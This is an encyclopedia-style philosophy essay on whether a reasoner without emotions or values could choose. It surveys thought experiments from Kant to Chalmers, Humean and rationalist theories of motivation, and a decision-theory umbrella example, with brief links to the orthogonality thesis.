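# Can an intelligent agent lack all values or emotion? The emotionless reasoner, choice and the badness of suffering

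## The emotionless reasoner and the questions it raises

The emotionless reasoner is an imaginary being in a family of philosophical thought experiments. It can prove theorems and predict how people will behave, but it doesn't feel pain, boredom, satisfaction or anything else. Philosophers have used it mostly to argue about what a desire is and which beings deserve moral concern. People also bring it up outside philosophy when they wonder whether a mind would reason better without its emotions.

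Several writers have proposed an emotionless reasoner, at least one of them without knowing that another had done so earlier, and the beings they describe are not all the same. Most people know the idea through Mr. Spock, the science officer in the television series *Star Trek*, but he is a poor example. His mother is human and his father is from the planet Vulcan, where people prize logic and distrust feeling. Asher-Perrin (2019), in *Spock and the Myth of “Emotion Versus Logic”*, follows him through five decades of episodes and films and finds that he has plenty of feelings and slowly learns to work with them. Full Vulcans are not emotionless either. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Sentience and Moral Status*, points out that they can presumably feel pain and pleasure, that they have emotions they have learned to control, and that they go through a bout of wild emotion every few years.

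When we imagine a mind like Spock's, it matters whether we remove its emotions or its values. An *emotionless reasoner* reasons well and has no feelings, but may or may not have goals. It could spend its whole life on number theory. A *valueless reasoner* reasons well and prefers nothing to anything else, whether or not it has feelings. It would not consider finishing a proof any better than leaving the page blank. People easily confuse the two, and this happens without comment in some of the best-known versions of the case.

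### From Kant's lectures to Chalmers's Vulcans

An early version of the emotionless reasoner appears in Immanuel Kant's *Lectures on Metaphysics*, in a remark that Chalmers quotes in a footnote. If we removed the faculty of pleasure and displeasure from all rational beings and enlarged their powers of cognition as far as we liked, they "would cognize all objects without being moved by them", and everything would be the same to them. The wording may not be Kant's own, because the remark is in volume 28 of the standard German edition, and volumes 24 to 29 contain notes that students took, according to the reference site *Kant in the Classroom*.

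Kant removes only feeling here and allows any amount of cognition. He concludes that these beings would also be indifferent to everything, but this does not follow from the meanings of the words. The dissertation *Kant's Theory of Emotion* describes how Kant puts feelings of pleasure and displeasure in one class of mental states and desires in another, so it is fair to ask why a being that lost its feelings would also lose its desires. The only reason he gives in the quoted lines is that such beings would lack "the faculty for being affected by objects", which nearly restates the claim.

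In his book *Mental Reality* (1994), Galen Strawson invented two races that are nearly mirror images of each other. One race, the Aldebaranians, has beliefs, sensations and thoughts but no affect. Aldebaranians also have what Strawson calls M states, which combine with their beliefs to make them move about in apparently purposeful ways. An Aldebaranian that believes there is water behind the hill, and is in the right M state, walks round the hill. An observer would say that it wanted the water. Strawson allows that "some may hold" that these creatures have desires, but he thinks desire is essentially connected to feeling. The blog post *Galen got there first* (2005) reproduces the passage. The blogger had been writing a dissertation around very similar creatures, called Neutrals, when he discovered Strawson's.

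Strawson's other race, the Weather Watchers, can think, feel and want but cannot act. They care about the weather but have no disposition to do anything about it. Strawson means overt public behaviour by "action", as Milligan notes in *Whimsical Desires*, so the Weather Watchers may still be mentally active. Strawson uses them to argue against the theory that wanting something is just being disposed to act to get it.

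Neil Roughley, in *Wanting and Affect*, accepts that conclusion and argues that wanting may not require feeling either. He imagines Disaffected Weather Watchers, who have lost the capacity for pleasure and displeasure as well. They still set standards for the weather and note whether it meets them, though Roughley admits that this would look pointless to us. On his account, wanting is the attitude that a person expresses by "Let it be the case that…", and acting and feeling pleased are both typical symptoms of it. If beings that want without acting are conceivable, he asks, why not beings that want without feeling? Strawson reports a "sense" that such beings would not desire anything, but Roughley complains that Strawson never gives a reason. The complaint is reasonable, though Roughley concedes that we might not call what is left "wanting" in the everyday sense.

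Peter de Marneffe introduced Spock into the philosophical literature in 2003, in an argument about well-being that Shur (2019) retells in *What is Good for Spock?* This Spock can believe, approve and disapprove, but he cannot enjoy anything, or be angry or afraid. His judgments about what he ought to do move him to act. He sets out to become a good officer of the starship Enterprise and succeeds. De Marneffe was arguing against the theory that a life goes well just to the extent that the person enjoys things, where enjoyment is an attitude (as when someone enjoys a quiet evening with a book) and not a bodily thrill. On that theory nothing could be good or bad for Spock, which de Marneffe found absurd. One reply Shur develops is that Spock might still be contented with his life. That may save the theory, but contentment is a feeling, so a completely emotionless reasoner would have to lack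 it too.

P. J. Eby, who writes about procrastination and motivation, brought the emotionless reasoner to a wider audience with *Spock's Dirty Little Secret* (2009), a post on the rationality forum LessWrong. As a boy, Eby studied logic in order to be like Spock, but found that it could check ideas and not supply them. He argues that a thinker needs some notion of what would be useful to come up with ideas worth checking, and that "for humans at least" only emotion can define "useful". Without emotion, a thinker would have no purpose and so nothing to start the reasoning. Eby reads the television Spock as driven by emotion throughout, since he loves Captain Kirk and longs for acceptance as a real Vulcan. His example of a truly emotionless being is Kai, an undead assassin from another science-fiction series, who says that the dead do not want anything. Kai will sleep in his freezer or go on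 a killing spree if someone asks him to, and he will accurately describe the likely consequences of either.

This argument has two weaknesses. Eby drops the qualification "for humans at least" when he later writes that you cannot have a purpose without an emotion. More seriously, he uses "emotion" very broadly. He relies on the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio's theory that bodily signals steer decisions by marking options as good or bad, and he adds that an emotion in his sense need not be conscious. An internal signal that marks a thought, option or outcome as one to pursue or avoid, whether or not anyone feels it, is better called a *valence signal*. A being with no feelings could have many valence signals. So Eby has shown at most that any reasoner needs some way of marking options, and Kai's apathy would come from lacking one. A commenter under the post similarly objected that Eby's claim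 is false or meaningless, depending on how one reads "emotion", and that an agent can pick out true hypotheses without having any goal. Eby replied that he had meant the narrowing down that happens before conscious evaluation begins.

Chalmers gave the case its most careful form because he wanted to know whether a being must be able to feel pleasure or suffering to matter morally. He thinks it need not. His *philosophical Vulcans* are conscious beings that perceive, think and act but have no affect. They need not behave just like humans, and they will not eat good food for enjoyment or shout in anger. But they may have projects, such as advancing science or helping the people around them, and may even look after their own interests, because they judge these things to be important. Chalmers also describes *pure thinkers*, who have rich conscious thoughts about mathematics or philosophy but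 no senses, affect or motivation to act. He then worries that they may still have some motivation, since a pure thinker seems to want to think. Removing that want would mean imagining a brute disposition to have one thought after another, and Chalmers says it is not clear that this is possible.

| Being | Feels pleasure or displeasure | Wants or pursues anything | Acts outwardly |
|---|---|---|---|
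| Kant's unfeeling rational beings | No | No, Kant concludes | Not specified |
| Strawson's Aldebaranians | No | Disputed; they have M states | Yes |
| Strawson's Weather Watchers | Yes | Yes | No |
| Roughley's Disaffected Weather Watchers | No | Yes, they set standards | No |
| De Marneffe's Spock | No enjoyment; contentment disputed | Yes, from judgments of what he ought to do | Yes |
| Kai, as Eby describes him | No | No | Yes, on request |
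| Chalmers's philosophical Vulcans | No | Yes | Yes |
| Chalmers's pure thinkers | No | No, unless they want to think | No |

Kant and Eby imagine a being without feeling as indifferent to everything, while Chalmers imagines it as a scientist. They cannot both be right about what losing feeling would do to a mind, and examining the imagined being cannot settle who is right, because each author built his answer into the description.

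### Feeling, wanting, judging and valuing

Some of the disagreement is about words, but three of the terms are fairly easy to distinguish. *Affect* is conscious feeling that is pleasant or unpleasant, such as pain, joy or grief. An *evaluative judgment* is a belief that something is good, bad or worth doing. A *final goal* is one an agent pursues for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is a means to something else.

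*Desire* is harder to define. As a working definition, a desire is a state that disposes its holder to bring something about. This is close to what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) describes as the most widely held theory, on which to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes likely to bring it about. Without the reference to belief, a woman with a tendency to stutter would count as desiring to stutter. Even so, the definition fits some cases badly. People can wish they had never been born, though they can do nothing about it. The Weather Watchers are in this position with everything they want.

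Rival theories give a different account of what is central to desire. For Strawson, it is a disposition to feel pleasure when the desired thing seems to be so. For Smithies, in *A Hedonic Theory of Desire*, it is a disposition to take pleasure in the desired thing when one imagines it. Peter Carruthers, in *Pleasure and Desire*, takes a desire to be a representation of an action or outcome, with pleasure as one component of the representation, and he says that many philosophers confuse desires with goal states. His view is less of a problem for the idea of an emotionless reasoner than it might appear, because he also holds that pleasure can be unconscious, as with the reward signals that the gut sends to the brain when it receives sugar or fat. On a third family of theories, to desire something is just to believe that it is good.

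Aldebaranians therefore have desires on the action theory of desire but not on Strawson's. This part of the dispute is about the word "desire", and we can avoid it by asking what such a being could do, whatever we call the state that moves it.

*Valuing* needs to be divided into a thin and a thick sense for the same reason. To value in the thin sense is to rank options in a way that guides choice. Thick valuing also involves caring about the thing, endorsing one's own preference for it, or having feelings about it. A philosophical Vulcan is stipulated to value in the thin sense. Chalmers allows that caring could be defined to include affect, in which case Vulcans do not care about anything, but he insists that what they do "certainly seems to count as a sort of valuing".

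All of these can be present in a small decision. Maria is at dinner, and her host offers her a second glass of wine. She liked the first and finds the thought of another pleasant, which is affect. Her inclination to hold out her glass is desire. She also believes that a second glass would be a bad idea because she has to drive home, and this is an evaluative judgment. She says no, ranking a safe drive above the wine, so she values the safe drive at least thinly. It is only a means to her small son's welfare, which she cares about for its own sake and values thickly.

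Maria might instead make the same judgment but take the wine anyway, in which case her judgment fails to govern what she does. She might take it while wishing she did not want it, as a person with a drinking problem may do, and so rank wine highest without endorsing that ranking. Or she might be tired and distracted, feel nothing about the wine or the drive, and say "no, thanks" because she has a rule about driving. Most people have turned down a drink in that state, which is some evidence that a person can make a single choice without any noticeable affect. It is much weaker evidence about a being that has never felt anything, since Maria adopted her rule when accidents frightened her.

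Finally, a valueless reasoner in Maria's position could work out its blood alcohol level after one glass and after two, and the probability of a crash in each case. It would also know what a crash would do to the child. But it would rank neither outcome above the other, so it would have no basis for accepting or refusing the host's offer of another glass.

### What has to be settled

One question is whether choice, or even thought, is possible without valuing. The valueless reasoner might not answer the host at all, and if it did, it is unclear in what sense it would have chosen to answer and not merely twitched. The same problem may apply to its thinking, because it would have to work out a blood alcohol level instead of something else.

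Emotionless reasoners raise a different question, which is whether an agent can value anything without feeling. If Kant's remark is right, the idea of a philosophical Vulcan is confused, and every emotionless reasoner lacks values. If Chalmers is right, lacking feeling and lacking values are independent, and a being could lack all feeling and still have a full set of final goals.

The remaining question is whether an emotionless reasoner could understand why suffering is bad if it has never had an experience that was bad to have. Such a reasoner might follow any mathematical proof and still, it seems, miss something about a toothache, though it is much clearer that it could describe the nerve involved. The blog post *Vulcan Interests and Moral Status* (2020) considers a Vulcan who is about to gain the capacity for feeling and could reasonably expect something wonderful to happen to it. The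 post expresses doubt that the Vulcan could even have the concept of something being wonderful. If that is right, the same doubt presumably applies to the concept of something being terrible.

The answers bear on the orthogonality thesis, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's claim that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. If good reasoning required particular values, or if nobody could fully understand suffering without wanting to prevent it, some of those combinations would be impossible.

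## The Humean view: without some valuing there is no choice

A reasoner without values can know everything relevant about a second glass of wine and still have no basis for accepting or refusing it. The usual explanation goes back to David Hume, who argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that reason alone never moves anybody to act. On what philosophers now call the *Humean view*, belief and reasoning motivate action only together with some desire. Iain Law, in *The Irrelevance of Direction of Fit*, calls the view "pretty standard" in the philosophy of mind, though he disputes one of the main arguments for it. Hume himself may not have held this view, and Sandis, in *Hume and the Debate on ‘Motivating Reasons’* (2009), concludes that he does not fit into the modern debate at all. But we can assess the argument later philosophers took from him without settling that question.

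### Hume's argument

In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of the *Treatise*, Hume divides reasoning into two kinds: demonstration, in which we compare ideas, as in mathematics, and probable reasoning, in which we learn from experience what causes what. He then considers whether either kind could start an action by itself.

Demonstrative reasoning does not seem to move us to act by itself. A merchant totals his accounts with someone because he wants to know what single sum will settle his debt. The addition is pure arithmetic, and a person with no debts could do it and then do nothing about the result. Probable reasoning is closer to action because it tells us what our actions will lead to, but Hume thinks the impulse to act still comes from somewhere else. Suppose a man dreads toothache and learns that sugar causes it. His reasoning explains why he becomes wary of sugar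 and not of salt, but he would not be wary of either if he did not mind toothache. Hume writes that it cannot concern us to learn that one thing causes another if "both the causes and effects be indifferent to us". In a later restatement he adds that facts which excite neither desire nor aversion are no motive to action "whether known or unknown". For a reasoner without values, every fact is of this kind.

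Hume infers that reason cannot resist a passion either. Only a contrary impulse can hold an impulse back, and if reason could produce one, it could also start an action. He makes his remark that reason is the slave of the passions in this context. He thinks that what people call a struggle between reason and passion is really a struggle between two passions, one so calm that they mistake it for reason.

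Hume's second argument is that passions don't represent anything. Thirst can't be false the way a belief that there is water in the well can. Since reason is concerned with truth and falsehood, a passion can be contrary to reason only through a false belief that comes with it, as when I long for a fruit until you convince me that it tastes bad. If no false belief is involved, Hume says, it isn't contrary to reason for a man to let the whole world be destroyed to spare his finger a scratch.

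The first argument depends on the premise that reason can do only these two things. Rationalists reject that premise because they think reason can also recognise what is worth doing. The second argument seems overstated. Hume compares being angry to being more than five foot high, but unlike height, a desire can be about something, such as a peach.

Hume's argument starts from the prospect of pain or pleasure, which suggests that a being without affect would have no motives. But his passions include calm ones, such as benevolence and the love of life, which "produce little emotion in the mind" and which we know more by their effects than by how they feel. Since he says they produce little emotion rather than none, he leaves open whether anything could move a being that felt nothing.

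### Beliefs, desires and direction of fit

Michael Smith (1987), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation*, defends the Humean view without denying that desires are about things. He relies on a difference in *direction of fit*, which is that a belief ought to match the world, whereas the world has to change to match a desire. The best-known illustration is Elizabeth Anscombe's shopping list, which Sobel and Copp discuss. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists may end up identical, but the shopper's list is like a desire and the detective's is like a belief. If the shopper has "butter" on his list and buys margarine, he has made a mistake in his shopping, and crossing out "butter" would not correct it. If the detective wrote "butter" when the man bought margarine, he should cross it out.

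Smith turns this into a test of how a state behaves when its holder notices that things are otherwise. Suppose I believe that there is milk in the fridge, and I also want there to be milk in the fridge. I open the door and see none. My belief tends to disappear, while my desire tends to persist and disposes me to go out and buy some. With this test in hand, his argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Anyone who acts for a reason has a goal.
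2. To have a goal is to be in a state that the world must fit.
3. Only desires are states of that kind.
4. So anyone who acts for a reason has a desire.

A belief is necessary too, because my desire for milk won't send me to the shop unless I think the shop sells it. Smith calls the desire and the belief together a *motivating reason*, which explains what a person did, even if it was a terrible reason for doing it. In a companion paper, Smith separates motivating reasons from the norms that govern what people ought to believe, want and do. The direction-of-fit argument concerns only motivating reasons, so someone can accept it without being a sceptic about morality. In a later retrospective, Smith still describes his own position as a version of moral rationalism.

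Sobel and Copp point out a weakness in the test. It compares a belief or desire with a second state, the *perception* that things are otherwise, and they worry that this departs from the original idea, which was about how beliefs and desires depend on the facts. The difference could matter because a belief can survive a contrary perception. A stick in water looks bent, for example, but I still believe it is straight. If we reply that I don't really take the stick to be bent, we seem to be using the notion of belief to explain what a belief is.

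But most of the controversy is about the third step. In *Clearing conceptual space for cognitivist motivational internalism*, Danielle Bromwich (2009) asks why a belief could not also be a state that the world must fit. Smith answers that such a state would be incoherent, since it would tend both to disappear and to persist when the person noticed that the world didn't match it. Bromwich replies that the two tendencies need not concern the same thing. Someone who believes that adultery is wrong would give up the belief if she found a decisive reason to think it false. The belief also disposes her to be faithful and to condemn adulterers, but it doesn't dispose her to *make* adultery wrong. This reply seems correct, and it means that Smith can't derive his conclusion from direction of fit alone.

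Smith's other argument is that depression can remove people's motivation while leaving intact their judgments about what is worth doing, so judgment and motivation must be separate states. Bromwich complains that he treats this as common knowledge, and she cites clinical studies in which depressed people also have distorted, unduly negative views of themselves and their future. Her complaint is fair, but it doesn't help her much, because a woman whose view of her future is too bleak may still correctly judge that she ought to call her mother. To know whether depression breaks the link between judgment and motivation, we would need evidence about depressed people's judgments of what they ought to do.

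Bromwich holds that all beliefs can motivate, and she imagines a researcher named Margot who supposedly believes that the flatback turtle is endangered. When a colleague asks whether she knew this, Margot shakes her head. She draws no conclusions from the turtle's being endangered and does not expect an article about flatbacks to mention it. It is hard to accept that she believes it at all. But Bromwich has to add that Margot has no desire to be dishonest, and a Humean will say that an ordinary person in Margot's place would nod because she wants to give her colleague a true answer.

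Philip Pettit replied in the same journal later that year with *Humeans, anti-humeans, and motivation* (1987). He thought that Smith had not identified the central issue, and he denied that Smith's arguments could settle it in the Humeans' favour.

The case of the valueless reasoner doesn't depend on whether Smith or Bromwich is right. Even if the belief that fidelity is right can move a person without any separate desire, that belief still places one course of action above another and steers the person who holds it. A reasoner that prefers nothing to anything else has no such state, whether we call it a belief or a desire. So we need only a weaker claim than Smith's, that a chooser must have some ranking of its options.

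### An umbrella and a forecast

Decision theorists separate an agent's beliefs from its values, so we can remove the values from one of their examples and see what is left. Suppose Maria is about to leave the house and thinks the chance of rain is 0.7. Being dry is worth 1 to her and being wet is worth 0, and carrying an umbrella subtracts 0.1 whether or not she uses it. To get the expected value of each option, we multiply the value of each possible result by its probability and add the products.

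| | Rain (0.7) | No rain (0.3) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Leave it at home | 0 | 1 | 0.3 |

Maria should take the umbrella, but this depends on how likely she thinks rain is. If she thought the chance was only 0.05, leaving the umbrella would have an expected value of 0.95 and she should leave it. (The two options have equal expected value when the chance is exactly 0.1.) Reasoning here redirects an impulse that Maria already has, which is the role Hume gave it.

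If every value is instead 0, including the value of carrying the umbrella, both options have an expected value of 0 whatever the chance of rain, so no belief about the weather can break the tie. The same is true if every value is 5, because only differences between values affect a decision.

Someone who loves getting wet might value being wet at 1 and being dry at 0, and dislike carrying umbrellas as much as Maria does. If, like Maria, he thinks the chance of rain is 0.7, leaving the umbrella is worth 0.7 to him and taking it is worth −0.1. They agree completely about the weather, but he should leave the umbrella and she should take it. So the facts about rain don't favour either option until we add what somebody wants.

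The same numbers tell us what it is worth to find something out. Suppose Maria could get a perfect forecast before leaving. On the 0.7 chance that it is for rain, she will take the umbrella and end up with 0.9. On the 0.3 chance that it is for a dry day, she will leave the umbrella and end up with 1. Before she looks, her expected value is therefore

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.93.

Without the forecast, her best option was worth 0.90. The forecast is worth the difference, 0.03, and she shouldn't give up more than that to get it. All of this gain comes from the dry days, when she avoids carrying an umbrella she doesn't need.

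For the valueless reasoner, the forecast is worth 0 minus 0. No other information would be worth more, because its options would still tie whatever it learned. The man who loves rain also gains nothing from this forecast, since he will leave his umbrella at home anyway, but he would gain by learning which street had the heaviest rain. Because the valueless reasoner would gain nothing from any information, it has no practical reason to learn anything or to avoid learning it. It makes no mistake if it happens to read the forecast every morning. Whether it could keep thinking at all without some goal is a separate problem.

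The calculation illustrates Hume's argument but doesn't independently prove it. Anyone who calculates expected values this way has already accepted that probabilities alone don't select an option, and a rationalist could reply that a fully rational agent would not have filled the table with zeros. Decision theory does make precise Hume's claim that facts could not concern someone who was indifferent to causes and effects. If every outcome has a value of zero, the forecast cannot improve the agent's choice.

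### Indifference and the absence of preferences

The all-zero table describes an *indifferent* reasoner, which is not quite the same as one with no preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a preference as a subjective evaluation of one item relative to another. To state the difference exactly, let *x* ≽ *y* mean that the agent ranks *x* at least as high as *y*.

An agent is indifferent between *x* and *y* if *x* ≽ *y* and *y* ≽ *x* both hold. Its preferences are *incomplete* if neither holds for at least one pair of options. If neither holds for any pair of different options, it has no preferences.

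Indifference and incompleteness feel similar, but a small improvement to one option will usually distinguish them. Maria is indifferent between two identical tins of soup, so if one has a coupon on it, she takes that one. She also has job offers in Lisbon and Oslo, and cannot rank either above the other. Oslo then offers another hundred euros a year. If she had been indifferent between the jobs, she would now prefer Oslo, but she still cannot rank them. Her preferences are incomplete, though they still give her plenty of guidance, since she would take either job over having no job.

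A coupon would not help the valueless reasoner choose, because it doesn't count the coupon as an improvement. This is true whether it ranks all outcomes equally or doesn't rank them at all. If it doesn't rank them, we shouldn't even write zeros in the umbrella table, because zeros would mean that it had compared the outcomes and found them equal. The difference could matter later, since a reasoner that judges everything to be equally good has made a judgment, and somebody might argue it out of that judgment. But no option ranks highest in either case, and both reasoners count as valueless.

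Something similar happens with the reasons behind preferences. Dietrich and List (2009) object that formal theories of rational choice leave out reasons, and they propose that an agent's preferences depend on which reasons motivate it and how it weighs combinations of those reasons against each other. If no reasons motivate an agent, then presumably it has the same empty set of reasons for every option, and the options all tie again.

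### What a tie-breaking rule supplies

People often break ties between options, so a reasoner without values might seem able to decide in the same way. Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser studied such cases in *Picking and Choosing* (1977). Sunstein's *Picking vs. Choosing* explains that, in their terms, a person *chooses* when differences in her preferences determine what she takes, and *picks* when her preferences are symmetrical and she just takes one. Their standard example of picking is taking one of several equally good items from a supermarket shelf. Stone's *Non-Reasoned Decision-Making* (2014) counts picking as one of four ways to decide when reasons don't single out an option, along with randomizing, deferring and judging.

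The old version of the problem is Buridan's ass, a hungry donkey halfway between two equal bales of hay. Marc Champagne notes in *Don't Be an Ass* (2015) that al-Ghazali, writing before Buridan, discussed a man between two equally tempting dates and concluded that we must be able to differentiate between similar things. Champagne agrees that indifference may come before an action but cannot prompt one, and he favours accepting picking as a capacity of its own. The social theorist Jon Elster looked instead for an ordinary cause, such as one option being more noticeable. Champagne objects that adding a cause turns picking back into choosing. This seems wrong, because a shopper may reach for a tin because the light happens to fall on it, without liking well-lit tins any better than others.

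If that is right, an engineer could build tie-breaking into a valueless reasoner, for example with a rule to take the first option on the list whenever all options tie. When the host offered a second glass of wine, the reasoner would then say yes or no. But it would have no reason for its answer, and it would give the opposite answer if the list were reversed.

It also would not supply a reason for breaking the tie, so the comparison with ordinary picking fails. Maria takes one of the two tins because she would rather have soup than stand in the aisle until the shop closes. The donkey prefers either bale to starving. Each prefers having one of the options to having neither, which makes it sensible to pick. The valueless reasoner has no such preference, so standing still, or even starving, is tied with the other options.

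Tossing a coin doesn't change this. *Why Be Random?* says that on the usual picture in Bayesian decision theory, a randomized decision is rationally permissible only when the options look equally attractive. To the valueless reasoner they always do, so it could toss a coin to decide whether to leave a burning building. But someone first has to settle which side stands for leaving. Elster points out in his Tanner Lectures that another lottery cannot be the general solution, and that at some stage a person simply has to pick. Shao (2025), in *Random Decisions as Rational Decisions*, argues that coin-tossing has a distinctive psychological benefit even in symmetrical cases, but only someone who cares about that benefit would have a reason to toss the coin.

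### Is the claim trivial?

A critic might say that the machine with the list prefers whatever comes first, but we can attribute preferences to anything this way. Any behaviour, even a stone rolling down a hill, counts as maximising utility if we assign 1 to what happened and 0 to everything that might have happened instead. So "choice requires valuing" may be true only because we are willing to call anything valuing.

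Smith's argument faces the same difficulty. Hopes and wishes also seem to be states that the world must fit, and Smith responds by widening "desire" to "pro-attitude", a general term for being in favour of something. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, he needs to be careful here, because if anything that gets a person to act counts as a desire, then of course there is a desire whenever somebody acts.

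We can reply that thin valuing, by definition, means ranking options *in a way that guides choice*, and the stone's utility function guides nothing. We wrote it down after the stone had stopped rolling, and we can't use it to predict what the stone will do tomorrow. We can test whether a ranking guides an agent by changing the ranking and the agent's information separately. If the ranking does guide the agent, changing its information about which actions lead to which results should make it switch to different means, and reversing the ranking should make it aim at different results.

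An ordinary thermostat fails the first half of this test. It turns the heating on whenever the room is below 19 degrees. If an electrician wires it to the air conditioner by mistake, its signal makes the room colder, and it keeps sending that signal. It has no information about what the signal does and never compares sending it with not sending it, so it doesn't rank options. We can still say that a correctly wired thermostat "wants" the room to be 19 degrees, as a convenient way of predicting what it will do. A more elaborate controller that tried out its signals and kept those that worked would be a borderline case.

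A traditional chess program values winning in the thin sense, at least within a game of chess, though we have no reason to suppose that it minds losing. It lists the legal moves, works out the possible replies several moves deep, scores each resulting position, and plays the move that leads to the best score it can secure. If a programmer gives it better information about an opening, it will play different moves to reach the same kind of position. If she reverses the sign of every score, it will look just as far ahead but choose moves that lead towards losing.

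A person who plays chess also ranks winning above losing, but her valuing usually involves much more. She may feel sick after a defeat, think she takes chess too seriously and wish she cared less, or let her nephew win. All this belongs to thick valuing. The contrast roughly matches one that Lauria and Deonna (2017), in *Reconsidering Some Dogmas about Desires*, draw between two dominant conceptions of desire, as a motivational state and as a positive evaluation. The chess program has desires in something like the first sense, but in the second only if we call a number in its memory an evaluation, which would stretch the word.

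The machine that takes the first option on its list fails the test, because it never uses its beliefs about where that option leads. Surprisingly, Kai, Eby's undead assassin, seems to pass. The killing sprees he goes on at other people's request take planning, and if his victims hide, he presumably has to look for them. He is thickly valueless at most, because while he carries out a request, he ranks results in a way that guides what he does, even though he got the ranking from somebody else and doesn't care about it.

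The critic can still reply that we have made the claim true by defining choice as selection guided by a ranking. This is partly fair. If somebody wants to call the list machine's output a "choice", we can only point out that it has little in common with what people do when they choose. But however we define choice, knowledge and computing power don't supply a ranking. A chess program could work out every possible game to the end, including which moves lead to checkmate and for which side, without assigning any scores. It would have far more information than any grandmaster, but no basis for moving one piece instead of another.

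### How little the ranking has to contain

Maria's table doesn't record how it feels to be wet. The arithmetic would be the same whether the 0.9 represented comfort or was a number in a machine that has never felt anything. So even if a chooser needs a ranking, it doesn't follow that it needs feelings. That would require a separate argument that nothing can have a ranking without affect.

Nor does the argument show that an agent must value any particular thing. The man who loves rain chooses as competently as Maria does. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an article about whether a highly intelligent agent could have any goal whatever, uses the example of a machine that makes as many paperclips as it can. The article suggests that such a machine might consist entirely of factual questions, such as how many paperclips a given action would produce and which action would produce a great many.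 The machine would not need to believe that paperclips are good, so the example separates thin valuing from evaluative judgment. But the factual questions are not enough, because a forecasting program could answer the same ones, print the answers and never make a paperclip. The paperclip machine also *performs* the action that scores highest. This connection between the answer and the action makes it a thin valuer, and adding more facts to the forecasting program would not create that connection.

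*AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) cites Hume in support of a stronger claim, that an advanced AI would use its intelligence to achieve its goals and would not conclude that they were pointless. That may be true, but it doesn't follow from the umbrella example, which shows only that an agent needs a ranking, not whether reasoning could revise it.

Neil Sinhababu defends a version of the Humean view that would close this gap. He holds that action always requires a desire, and that reasoning can change our desires only if its premises already include a desire. If he is right, a valueless reasoner could never reason its way to a first preference, and could acquire one only in some other way, such as by accident or from an engineer. His second claim is much more controversial than the need for a ranking. According to Hubin's *What's Special about Humeanism*, opponents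 of the Humean view usually admit that our desires give us reasons, but argue that reasons have other sources too. They could agree that a reasoner cannot choose while it has no values, but deny that a good enough reasoner would remain valueless for long.

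## The rationalist view: reason can give aims to a being without desires

On the *rationalist view*, recognising a reason can by itself motivate a rational being. So a reasoner that started with no values could get its first ranking of the options by working out what is worth doing.

### A curse that removes feeling

Michele Campolo's thought experiment *Cursed* is a simple introduction to the view. A curse has left you unable to have any positive or negative feelings. Injuries don't hurt, nothing makes you anxious or excited, and you aren't even curious. You also can't die, and if somebody stabs you, your body recovers fully. You can't lift the curse, and nobody else is under it. When you see a friend laughing, you still understand that she feels good, but you can't imagine or remember what that is like. What do you do?

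Campolo borrows four kinds of motive from the philosopher Michael Huemer: appetites such as hunger, emotions such as anger, prudence (concern for your own interests), and impartial reasons, as when you see that something would be fair or honest. The curse takes away appetites and emotions. It also leaves very little need for prudence, since nothing can hurt or kill you. Campolo guesses that at least some people would then help others, because nothing else would seem worth doing. He also asks whether you would completely change your behaviour if harming people now gave you some pleasure. Most of us expect we would be tempted but would still have our old reasons not to harm them.

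The guess is probably right about some people, but they had feelings before the curse. The curse removes their feelings and leaves their beliefs and habits, including any belief they already had that other people's suffering matters. A nurse who has looked after patients for twenty years might well carry on. But if reason alone determined people's aims, a man who had cared only about beating his rivals at chess, or one who had sworn to ruin his brother, should also turn to helping people. If each carried on with his old plans, the natural explanation would be that he had kept his old values. Campolo claims only that *some* people would help, and they might do so because of reason alone or because they had kept their old values. A being born under the curse would be a better test, and it is much less obvious what such a being would do.

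"Nothing else seems worth doing" also raises a problem, because ruling out the other options doesn't make the last one attractive. If chess and revenge no longer seem worth doing at all, helping people is better than doing nothing only if it still seems worth doing. Rationalists and Humeans disagree about what could make it seem so.

A Humean can say that it is a desire without feeling. In *Desire as Belief* (1988), David Lewis describes a university department that has to choose between two candidates. Neiss is your old friend and is fair-minded and easy to work with. Meane is the opposite but slightly better at philosophy. You reluctantly vote for Meane because you believe that hiring him would be good, all things considered. A belief seems to have moved you against all your desires. Lewis replies that you also had a desire to hire the best candidate, but it was *cold*, whereas your desire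 to have Neiss as a colleague was *warm* and came with enthusiasm. He writes, "Nobody ever said that only the warm desires can move us". If that is right, the cursed helper may be acting on cold desires.

It also matters what the curse removes. The blog post *Valence & Normativity* describes a model in which one part of the brain produces thoughts and another assigns each thought a positive or negative number, called a valence signal. If "I'm going to get up" gets a positive number, the thought stays and you will probably get up. If it gets a negative one, another thought replaces it. A curse that removed only feelings might leave these signals working, and then you could still go out and help people. If it removed the signals too, it is hard to see on this model how you would get out of bed. Campolo says that he isn't predicting what would happen to a real person who lost this capacity,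 so the model doesn't refute him. But it offers another explanation of why a cursed person might help.

### Nagel on prudence and other people

In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), Thomas Nagel tried to explain how a reason could produce a desire instead of depending on one. He accepts that whenever someone acts intentionally, we can say that she wanted to do what she did, but he thinks this is less informative than it looks. Some desires, such as hunger, just come over us. Others are *motivated*, meaning that we arrive at them by thinking. A hungry man who finds nothing appetising in the fridge wants to go to the shop, and this motivated desire depends on an unmotivated one, his hunger. Nagel proposes that not all motivated desires depend on unmotivated ones. Sometimes a person recognises a reason and acts on it, and "she wanted to" adds only that the reason moved her.

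Nagel's main example is prudence. Suppose Maria learns that one of her teeth will hurt badly next month unless she sees a dentist this week. It doesn't hurt now, but she goes. A Humean will say that she has a desire now not to suffer later. Nagel argues that, on that view, if she lacked this desire, she would have no reason this week to prevent a pain that she knows she will have every reason to stop next month. If she wanted something else badly enough today, she might even have a reason to sabotage her own later plans. Nagel finds this absurd. He thinks that prudence depends on seeing the present as one time among others in a single life, so that a reason Maria will have next month already counts this week.

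Nagel argues that altruism has the same structure as prudence, with people in place of times. Maria is one person among others who are equally real. If her toothache is a reason for somebody to do something about it, so is her neighbour's, and both give a reason to anyone who can help. In his view, a person who cannot see this is cut off from other people, much as an imprudent person is cut off from her own future.

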